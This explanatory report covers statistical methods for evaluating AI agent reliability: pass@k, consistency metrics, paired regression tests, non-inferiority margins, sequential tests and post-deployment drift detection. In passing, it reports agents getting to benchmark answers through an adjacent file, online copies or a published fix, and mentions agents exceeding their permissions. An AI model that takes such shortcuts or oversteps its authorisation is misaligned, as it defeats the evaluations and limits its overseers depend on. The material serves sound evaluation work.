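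Newer models show the same spread in cost. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench with 39 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The finding about reasoning effort may not hold for newer models. GPT-5.4 solved 36 tasks at low effort, 37 at medium and 38 at the two highest settings. That points the other way, though a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

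Prices also change after a test. For example, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. If the shop stores token counts, with cached tokens counted separately, it can recalculate the cost of old runs at current prices.

### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails different ones at random. Two other measures do. For one task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds on the task with probability p each time, independently, then

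pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The engineers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs of the task, of which s succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(s, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The second formula therefore gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeeded, six of the ten pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because s varies by chance. The engineers then average the estimates over all tasks.

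Here are three agents that each succeed in 80% of their runs.

| How the agent succeeds | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always on half the tasks, 60% of the time on the others | 99.5% | 54% |
| Always on four fifths of the tasks, never on the others | 80% | 80% |

Retries help the first agent most, as pass@5 shows. A programmer who can run the tests on five of its patches will almost always find one that works. The third agent is much easier to manage for a team that can't tell good runs from bad ones, because the engineers can find the tasks the agent always fails and send them to a person.

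Pass^5 is the chance that five attempts at the same request all succeed, so it shows whether customers in the same situation get the same treatment. If the next five customers arrive with different, randomly chosen requests, the chance that they all get the right result is instead 0.8^5, or 33%, for all three agents.

When pass^k is far below the average success rate, the engineers need to find out why runs of the same task differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines randomness in the model and environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan from run to run. A clearer refund policy might fix the ambiguous instructions without changing the model.

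### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), measures more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. It uses twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, to measure four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks |
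| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent knows when it has failed | 1 − the mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity |

In the consistency formula, p is the observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The consistency dimension also covers whether the agent uses the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and spends similar amounts of money and time. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. The separate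 safety score can hide one too, since an agent that commits a grave violation (weighted 1) in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (weighted 0.25) in 4%.

The study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench. To measure robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail, and changed the names and formats of data. They asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and had GPT-4o check the traces for violations.

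Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years, with reliability improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failed tool calls well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds, the most serious violation for the shop, were still the most common.

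Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores and later corrections. The preprint's consistency formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers spotted the error independently. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which predates the correction. The tracker's scores now range from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file next to the question and through copies online, and they closed both routes. The overall pattern remained after these corrections and the addition of four newer models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

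### Objections to the metrics

How slow the progress looks depends partly on the scale. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The gap to a perfect reliability score shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, even though the range seems narrow. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and is already at least 0.84 for every agent, so it has little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues note in their summary that a straight line through the trend would reach 100% within three years, but they don't expect this because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

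Some of the metrics are also less independent of accuracy than the study suggests. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its squared error is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so its predictability score equals its success rate. If that rate rises from 60% to 80%, so does the score, although the agent is no better at recognizing its mistakes. High accuracy also guarantees high consistency. An agent that succeeds in 97% of runs must score at least (2 × 0.97 − 1)², or 0.88, however its failures are spread. An agent can also be consistent because it nearly always fails. The tracker's least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69.

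The high scores for coping with failed tool calls are also somewhat suspect. The test made 20% of calls fail, but in the published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. With the stated chances of recovery (30%, 50% and 70%), only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent, so many runs would contain no fault visible to the agent.

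A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that. In the summary, they say unpredictable failures stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision. Nadgir and colleagues offer some support for both sides. In repeated runs of five OpenAI models on CORE-Bench, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. But the agents succeeded 93% of the time while reporting an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted which runs would succeed no better than guessing. If the shop sent every low-confidence refund to a person, an agent like this would hand over most of its work, and the refunds it handed over would be no more likely to be wrong than the ones it kept.

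Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is useless, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that operators drop or reweight metrics that don't suit their purpose. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds metrics for whether an agent can recover from errors and whether people can control it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the weighting problem by reporting each metric separately, with a minimum that evaluators set before the runs. This would suit the shop better than a single score, which could let steady costs offset refunds to the wrong people.

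Engineers in other fields define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues consider this impractical for general agents, which have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of requests. It is more practical for the shop, which has a written definition of failure and a support queue that shows what customers ask for. If the shop's agent pays the wrong person once in 2,000 runs and handles 500 requests a day, it has a 78% chance of getting through a day without such a payment and a less than 0.1% chance of getting through a month.

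## Telling a quality regression from chance variation

Suppose the shop's engineers rewrite part of the agent's prompt and repeat the test on all 200 tasks. The old version succeeded in 79% of its runs and the new one succeeds in 77% (these numbers are invented too). The difference may be a regression, a fall in quality caused by a change the operator made. It may also be chance, because even an unchanged agent can get a different score each time it takes the same test.

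Chance alone can change an agent's score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A temperature of zero should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, but one combination's scores at zero still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. With another model and harness, lowering the temperature to zero cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Engineers should therefore test at the temperature they use for customers and account for the variation statistically.

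### Comparing the versions task by task

Both versions of the agent should attempt the same tasks several times, with the same graders, starting states and limits. The engineers then calculate the difference between the two versions' success rates on each task.

| Task | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Claim for $140 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −0.4 |
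| Refund on a sale item | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +0.2 |

The average of all 200 differences is −2 points, the same as the gap between the overall rates. But this paired comparison is more precise, because subtracting removes the difficulty that both versions share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it whenever two models have answered the same questions. The variance of the differences is

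Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The covariance is positive when the versions find the same tasks hard, as two versions of one agent nearly always do.

The standard error measures how far an average typically falls from its true value by chance. For a paired comparison it is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. With 200 tasks and an s of 0.25, the standard error is 0.25 / √200, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference of −2 points, from −5.5 to +1.5 points.

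If each version's success rates have a standard deviation of 0.30 across tasks, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 3.0 points. The shop would need nearly three times as many tasks to match the precision of the paired comparison.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Each version made 1,000 runs, but the n in the formula is 200, the number of tasks. If the agent misreads the policy on sale items, it may fail that task on all five runs, and the last four failures add little information about how it handles other requests. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. Pooling gives a 95% interval of ±2.5 points around the old version's 79% success rate. Averaging the five runs of each task and using the 200 averages gives ±4.2 points.

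Different tasks can also be related. Suppose the engineers wrote the 200 tasks from 40 support tickets, with five variants of each. A prompt change that confuses the agent about one ticket will probably affect all five variants. Clustered standard errors allow for this:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²)

A deviation is a task's difference minus the average difference. When the deviations within a group have the same sign, they add up and the standard error grows. When they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

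The effect depends on how similar the tasks in a group are. With m tasks per group and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.2 between the shop's variants would multiply the variance by 1.8 and raise the standard error to 2.4 points, so the 200 tasks would give about as much precision as 110 unrelated ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores on real benchmarks vary when problems share a source. When 100 math problems came from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of a model's score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than math problems from the same template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

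Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu resampled whole projects, a method closely related to using clustered standard errors. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Estimating ρ from other agents' earlier results raised coverage to about 95%. The shop is at less risk with 40 tickets, but a suite built from three or four long scenarios would have this problem.

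The normal approximation behind the 1.96 is also poor for small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The error is probably small for the shop's full suite but can be serious for parts of it. If the agent passes all 30 handover tasks on one attempt each, the usual formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 89% to 100%. For comparing two versions on few tasks, they recommend Bayesian intervals.

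### Why "no significant drop" proves little

The interval from −5.5 to +1.5 includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant. The data are also compatible with a loss of five points, so it would be a mistake to report that quality hasn't changed. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

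If a team can release any version that shows no statistically significant drop, it has an incentive to test less. With 50 tasks, the standard error would be 3.5 points, so a measured drop of 5 points would have a 95% interval from −11.9 to +1.9. Because that interval includes zero, the team could release the version, although a larger test might have shown a significant drop.

Published results need the same caution. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code on 50 tasks, using the same model, and found no significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed. By a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the standard error of a comparison with one run per task is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For 50 tasks and a success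 rate of 50%, that is 7 percentage points. A trend over 35 releases contains more information than a comparison of two, but the study could still have missed a gain of a few points. The evidence for a change in token use is stronger, since later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. The project's automated software checks caught none of the specific losses of quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe.

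### Ruling out a drop that matters

In a non-inferiority test, the engineers choose the largest drop they could accept, called the margin, and check whether the data rule out anything worse. If the margin is 3 points, the new version passes when the lower bound for the difference is above −3. Only the lower side matters here, so a one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96:

−2.0 − 1.645 × 1.77 = −4.9

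The new version fails, because a drop of up to 4.9 points remains plausible.

With 200 tasks, the new version would have to score almost as well as the old one to pass. Two equally good versions would pass only 52% of the time. The number of tasks needed for a given chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + z)² × s² / (margin + true difference)²

For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, z is 0.84. If the versions are equally good, n is 2.49² × 0.25² / 0.03², or about 430 tasks. If the new version is really one point worse, a drop the shop would accept, the test needs about 970 tasks. Tests with fewer tasks can detect only large differences.

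Many published improvements are too small for the tests behind them to detect reliably. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median margin of 3.4 points between methods for automatically improving agents in nine papers. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 5 independent runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The engineers can combine the non-inferiority test with the ordinary interval to reach one of three results.

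- **Acceptable:** the one-sided lower bound is above −3.
- **Worse:** the lower bound is below −3, and the whole 95% interval is below zero.
- **Undecided:** neither of these applies.

| Tasks | Measured difference | One-sided lower bound | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −3.0 to +4.0 | Acceptable |
| 200 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −5.5 to +1.5 | Undecided |
| 200 | −5.0 | −7.9 | −8.5 to −1.5 | Worse |
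| 1,250 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −2.9 to −0.1 | Acceptable |

In the last row, the new version has almost certainly lost some quality, but the loss is within the margin. Medical researchers, who developed these tests, sometimes get the same result. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, describe a breast cancer trial with a margin of 2.5 percentage points. A single dose of radiotherapy during surgery stayed within that margin, although the cancer came back locally in 24 patients who had it and only 11 who had the usual treatment. With longer follow-up, the difference grew to 3.2 points.

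The margin should therefore reflect what a loss costs and what the operator gets in return. If the new version saves 18 cents a run and each extra failure costs $6, a drop of 3 points cancels out the saving. Cuzick and Sasieni stress that researchers should set the margin before the trial. An engineer who has already seen the −4.9 could easily find reasons for a margin of 5. They also note that European and American drug regulators generally prefer a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter. With that rule, the shop would need about 545 tasks instead of 430. (How the result decides a release is a matter for the section on the evaluation gate.)

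Sloppy testing makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test. In a medical trial, patients who don't follow their assigned treatment make the two groups more alike. Broken tasks have a similar effect, because both versions fail them. If a tenth of the shop's tasks were impossible, a drop of 3.3 points on the others would appear as a drop of 3.0 points overall. An inaccurate judge can hide much more of a difference. In the earlier example, it shrank a true difference of 10 points to 5.5.

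Small losses can also add up. If each of five releases is 2 points worse than the one before, each may pass even though the agent loses 10 points overall. For a related reason, Cuzick and Sasieni recommend adding a second comparison, against no treatment. The shop can likewise compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

### What to do when the result is undecided

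A team can collect more data by adding tasks or by running the existing ones more often. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from both chance variation between runs and the choice of tasks in the suite, while extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance variation between runs. Suppose that with five runs per task, 60% of the variance in the shop's differences comes from chance variation between runs, and the other 40% arises because the new prompt helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

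| Test | Runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 200 tasks, 10 runs each | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 400 tasks, 5 runs each | 2,000 | 1.3 points |
| 430 tasks, 5 runs each | 2,150 | 1.2 points |
| 200 tasks, 46 runs each | 9,200 | 1.2 points |

Adding tasks is clearly a better use of runs than repeating the same tasks. But repeating them helps more than people might expect, because results often vary more between runs than between tasks. Wang compared many pairs of models and found this on most benchmarks. For two versions of a model from the same starting point in training, the standard error from variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified was about six times that from variation between tasks.

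Extra runs may also be cheaper than new tasks for a single decision, since somebody has to write the tasks. At 24 cents a run, the test with 46 runs per task costs about $3,400 more than the one with 430 tasks, but if each of the 230 new tasks costs $50 to write and check, the shop spends $11,500 on them. It can reuse those tasks, so by the fourth comparison of this size they have saved more than they cost. They also cover requests that the old suite left out.

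While they wait for more data, the engineers can look at the tasks whose results changed most. Small changes are weak evidence. If an unchanged agent passes a task 80% of the time, it has about a 9% chance of passing all five runs in one test and three or fewer in the next. A drop from five successes to none is much stronger evidence, because chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 comparisons even for a task the agent passes half the time. If one or two tasks among 200 show such a drop, it very likely has a specific cause.

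Run traces may show whether a drop in quality is a regression. If the new version refuses the $140 claim because the rewritten prompt includes "never exceed $100" but doesn't mention handovers, the engineers have found a regression, whatever the overall average is. If the trace shows a correct handover but the grader failed the run, they should check the task and grader instead. The changed code can also suggest where to look. Ben Sghaier and colleagues linked drops in quality most often to changes in how the harness communicates with the model and manages the conversation history.

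Rerunning only the tasks that got worse is fine for diagnosis, but engineers must not replace the old results with the new ones. Some of those tasks did badly by chance and will do better the second time, while the tasks that did well by chance keep their lucky results, so the new version would appear to recover even if nobody had fixed it.

### False regressions from the test environment

A paired comparison is valid only if the environment stays the same. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processor settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, a difference larger than many gaps between leading models.

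Two things caused this increase. Under the strictest limits, the software stopped any run that exceeded its allowance even briefly, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, since most of the runs that no longer hit an error would have failed anyway. Above triple the allowance, agents began to solve tasks by methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models started by installing a large set of programming libraries, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less.

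On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the usual memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points. The shop's agent mostly calls databases and sends emails, so memory probably matters even less, but slow tools and the three-minute limit could affect its success rate in a similar way. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when many people used it, though they didn't measure this formally. They advise skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

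Changing what an agent can access can have much larger effects. The coding company Cursor found that in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These restrictions improved the test, but if a team introduced them between testing an old version and a new one, it would see a drop of about 14 or 21 points that the new version didn't cause.

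Missing tasks can also distort a comparison. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure problems. A paired comparison should include only tasks with a completed run from both versions, and the engineers should check why the others are missing.

The best protection against changes in the environment is to rerun the old version instead of reusing last month's results. Engineers can alternate runs of the old and new versions on the same machines, so that a temporary slowdown affects both. They can also test the old version against itself. If the two results differ by 4 points when the standard error is under 2, something in the environment has probably changed.

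### Looking at the results more than once

The 5% false positive rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single look at the data, at a sample size chosen in advance. Engineers who check results as they come in and stop at the first significant difference have a higher false positive rate, because each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If the two versions are equally good, engineers who check at five evenly spaced points will find a significant difference about 14% of the time. With ten checks, the rate is about 19%.

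Trying several analyses of the same data can also make chance variation look like a real effect. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analyzed experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. Each model could revise its analysis over ten rounds after seeing the results. The models reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of cases, about twice the expected 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. An engineer who tries several rules for excluding slow runs takes the same risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. If the standard deviation between complete runs of a test is 1.5 points, the best of three will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

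Sequential tests let engineers check the results repeatedly without raising the error rate. The classic example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop wants to check quickly whether its agent's success rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. The engineers run tasks in random order, once each, and keep a running score that starts at 1. A failure is 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate (30% against 20%), so each failure multiplies the score by 1.5. Each success multiplies it by 0.875 (70% against 80%). The engineers conclude that quality has fallen if the score reaches 16, and that it hasn't if the score drops to 0.21. These limits keep false alarms to about 5% and missed drops to about 20%.

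Seven failures in a row or twelve successes in a row would end the test. On average, it takes roughly 50 to 75 runs when the true rate is 80% or 70%, compared with about 110 for a fixed-size test. It takes longer if the true rate is between those two values. It also assumes that the old version's rate is known exactly.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to agents and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In experiments with five models and three types of task, the test needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed-size test. Bhardwaj also compares patterns of behavior, such as which tools an agent calls. This comparison detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. It is useful as an early warning, but a version that behaves differently isn't necessarily worse.

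Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever it shows. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine tests, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts. Its results differed from those of the full tests by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. That is close enough for many purposes, but a 2.2-point error would be most of the shop's 3-point margin. The tests also used questions and writing tasks, not agents.

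Engineers who want to stop testing whenever they like can use anytime-valid methods. *CELEUS* (2026) contrasts these with ordinary intervals, which may fail when results are checked repeatedly. Many anytime-valid methods rely on e-values, which resemble the winnings from a series of bets. Someone starts with $1 and bets on each new result that the agent has got worse, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if it hadn't. If quality hasn't fallen, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that this protection holds even when testers choose the next cases based on earlier results. However, anytime-valid intervals are wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size.

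The shop's undecided result raises this problem too, because adding tasks and testing again is a second look. If the engineers use the 5% rule at 200 tasks and again at 430, they have about an 8% chance of accepting a version that is really 3 points worse. They can avoid this by planning for two looks from the start and allowing a 2.5% error at each, which means using 1.96 standard errors for the lower bound both times. The lower bound at the first look is then −5.5, so the result is still undecided. They expand the suite to 545 tasks for the second look. If the difference is now −0.6 points, the lower bound is −2.7, and the new version is acceptable.

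## Detecting drift after deployment

Drift is a change in an agent's measured or real quality over time without a deliberate change to the agent. Once the shop's agent serves real customers, they may send different requests, the provider may change the model behind its interface, or a tool or website may start to behave differently. An agent that saves notes between runs may also save bad ones. Sometimes only the grader has changed, so the measured success rate changes even though the agent works as well as before.

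| What drifted | Sign in the traces | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Some types of request become more common, but success within each type stays the same | Recalculate success with the old shares; replay old requests, which should still succeed |
| Model | Wording, tool choices or token counts shift for all types of request at once | Rerun a fixed task set in the sandbox, with unchanged tools and an empty memory |
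| Tools and websites | One tool returns new errors, drops fields or slows down | Send the tool a saved call and compare its reply with the stored one |
| Stored memory | The same request goes differently depending on which notes the agent has loaded | Replay a request with an empty memory and with an older copy of the memory |
| Grader | Verdicts change, but complaints, reversed refunds and step counts don't | Regrade a frozen set of traces that people have labeled |

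The engineers should check the grader first, because a changed grader would distort the other results. If the grader is sound and the agent does worse on the fixed tasks than before, the likely cause is the model, or a harness that updated itself. If the agent does as well as before on the fixed tasks while live success falls, the cause lies in something the sandbox leaves out, such as the live tools. The engineers can make these comparisons only if they saved requests, tool replies and copies of the memory while the agent was working well. They should replay refund requests only in the sandbox, to avoid paying anyone twice.

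### A change in the mix of requests

Suppose the live agent succeeds on 92% of easy requests and 72% of hard ones (invented numbers again). When hard requests rise from 20% to 40% of the total, overall success falls by four points:

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 72% = 88%

0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 72% = 84%

To see whether the agent itself has changed, the engineers calculate the success rate for each type of request, then average those rates, weighting each by that type's old share of requests.

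| | Share of hard requests | Success on easy | Success on hard | Overall | With the old shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 92% | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| More hard requests | 40% | 92% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Fewer hard requests, worse agent | 10% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 86% |

In the second row, the agent is as good as before. In the third, it does worse on both types of request, but the overall rate doesn't show this because customers sent easier requests.

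The fall to 84% still matters to customers, because at 500 requests a day it means 20 more failures daily. Improving how the agent handles hard requests might help, but going back to an older version wouldn't.

The engineers have to define the types by something in the request itself, such as a claim above $100 or an item bought on sale. If they called a request hard because the agent had failed it, every loss of quality would look like a rise in hard requests. The requests within a type can also change. Sale-item requests might start to involve gift cards, and the agent would then do worse on them even though it hadn't changed. The engineers could detect this by replaying old sale-item requests, because those would still succeed.

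Measuring the success rate on less common types of request takes more than a day of data. If the engineers grade 200 runs a day and 20% are hard requests, the daily success rate on hard requests comes from 40 runs and has a 95% interval of about 14 percentage points either side. A week of data narrows this to about 5 points either side.

### A changed model behind the same name

An operator who calls a model over the internet can't see whether the provider has changed it. To find out how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token, which measure how likely the model was to pick each candidate. Because these vary slightly even between identical requests, the researchers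 compared their average over 24 requests with their average over the previous 24.

Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes in just over four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable because anyone can download them. None occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. Checking hourly costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test.

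The method can show that something has changed, but not whether the change did any harm. New weights, a new system prompt and different chips can all alter the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model alters which one it outputs. The shop could run such a cheap check every hour and rerun its fixed task set whenever it detects a change.

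The time of day and day of the week may also affect an agent's results. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in its performance, even though the model version, settings and prompt stayed the same. The study covered only one task and one old model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown, but rerunning the fixed tasks at the same hour and weekday as the baseline takes no extra work.

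Public daily tests are less useful for explaining a drop. *GardenBench* (2026), a small test meant to run every day, showed a slight fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. The timing is consistent with those changes causing the fall, but a slight fall over one day could easily be chance.

### Tools and stored memory

The kettle failure could have started as tool drift. Suppose the payment service used to return a refund number straight away, then began to ask for confirmation first. The agent would still tell customers that their refunds had gone through. It would also still pass the fixed tasks, because the sandbox contains a copy of the old service. A daily test call to the live service, using a dummy order, would show that the reply no longer included a refund number. Websites can change in the same way, as they did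 for the OSWorld tasks.

Memory can spread one mistake to many runs. If a manager once allows a refund after 45 days, the agent might save the note "late refunds are allowed" and apply it to everyone. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures whether a stored memory changes the agent's next action, meaning the tool it picks, the arguments it passes or the way it organizes its calls. It separately measures whether this change affects security or task completion later in the run. Separating the two is useful because a memory can change the agent's plan without doing any harm.

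Some researchers believe that agents also get worse simply through long use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific numbers, with the success rate falling from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that have drifted. Rath measures drift with an index of 12 components, including the consistency of answers and the order of tool calls. But all 847 workflows were simulated, so the results follow from how Rath modeled the agents and are not evidence that deployed agents decay. Some results are also partly built into the definition of drift. For example, drifted systems needed three times as much human intervention, but the rate of human intervention is one of the index's components.

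Replaying real events is a better way to study long use. *ReLiveGym* (2026) has eight tasks, each of which replays weeks of recorded data in its original order. Every agent gets the same events, so changes in the world can't explain a difference between two agents. A single model's results still varied substantially between repeated runs, so one deployment that goes badly after a month is weak evidence of decay.

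Other papers use "drift" to mean something other than change over time. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) is about agents that exceed their permissions within a run, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) is about differences between answers to the same prompt.

### A changed grader

A model judge can change for the same reasons as the agent's model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an unannounced update to GPT-4o reversed the result of an experiment, though this is based on only eight runs. If the shop's judge becomes stricter, the measured success rate falls, and the engineers may spend days looking for a fault the agent doesn't have.

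The remedy is to have the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled traces. Changes in customers or in the agent can't affect these traces, so if the judge's agreement with the labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this into an automatic rule with two alarms, both based on the betting method from the previous section. One monitors the live scores, and the other the gap between the judge and the human labels. If the gap alarm goes off before the live-score alarm or soon after it, the rule attributes the drift to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the drift to the product.

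Li tested the rule on two real changes to a judge. When a different Gemini model replaced the original, the rule identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder because it also set off the live alarm, but the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, an ordinary significance test repeated on the latest results, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The main limitation is that Li didn't test agent traces, which are longer and harder to judge than the texts in the study. The rule also attributes the drift to the judge when both the judge and the agent have drifted, so the engineers should check the agent again after dealing with the judge.

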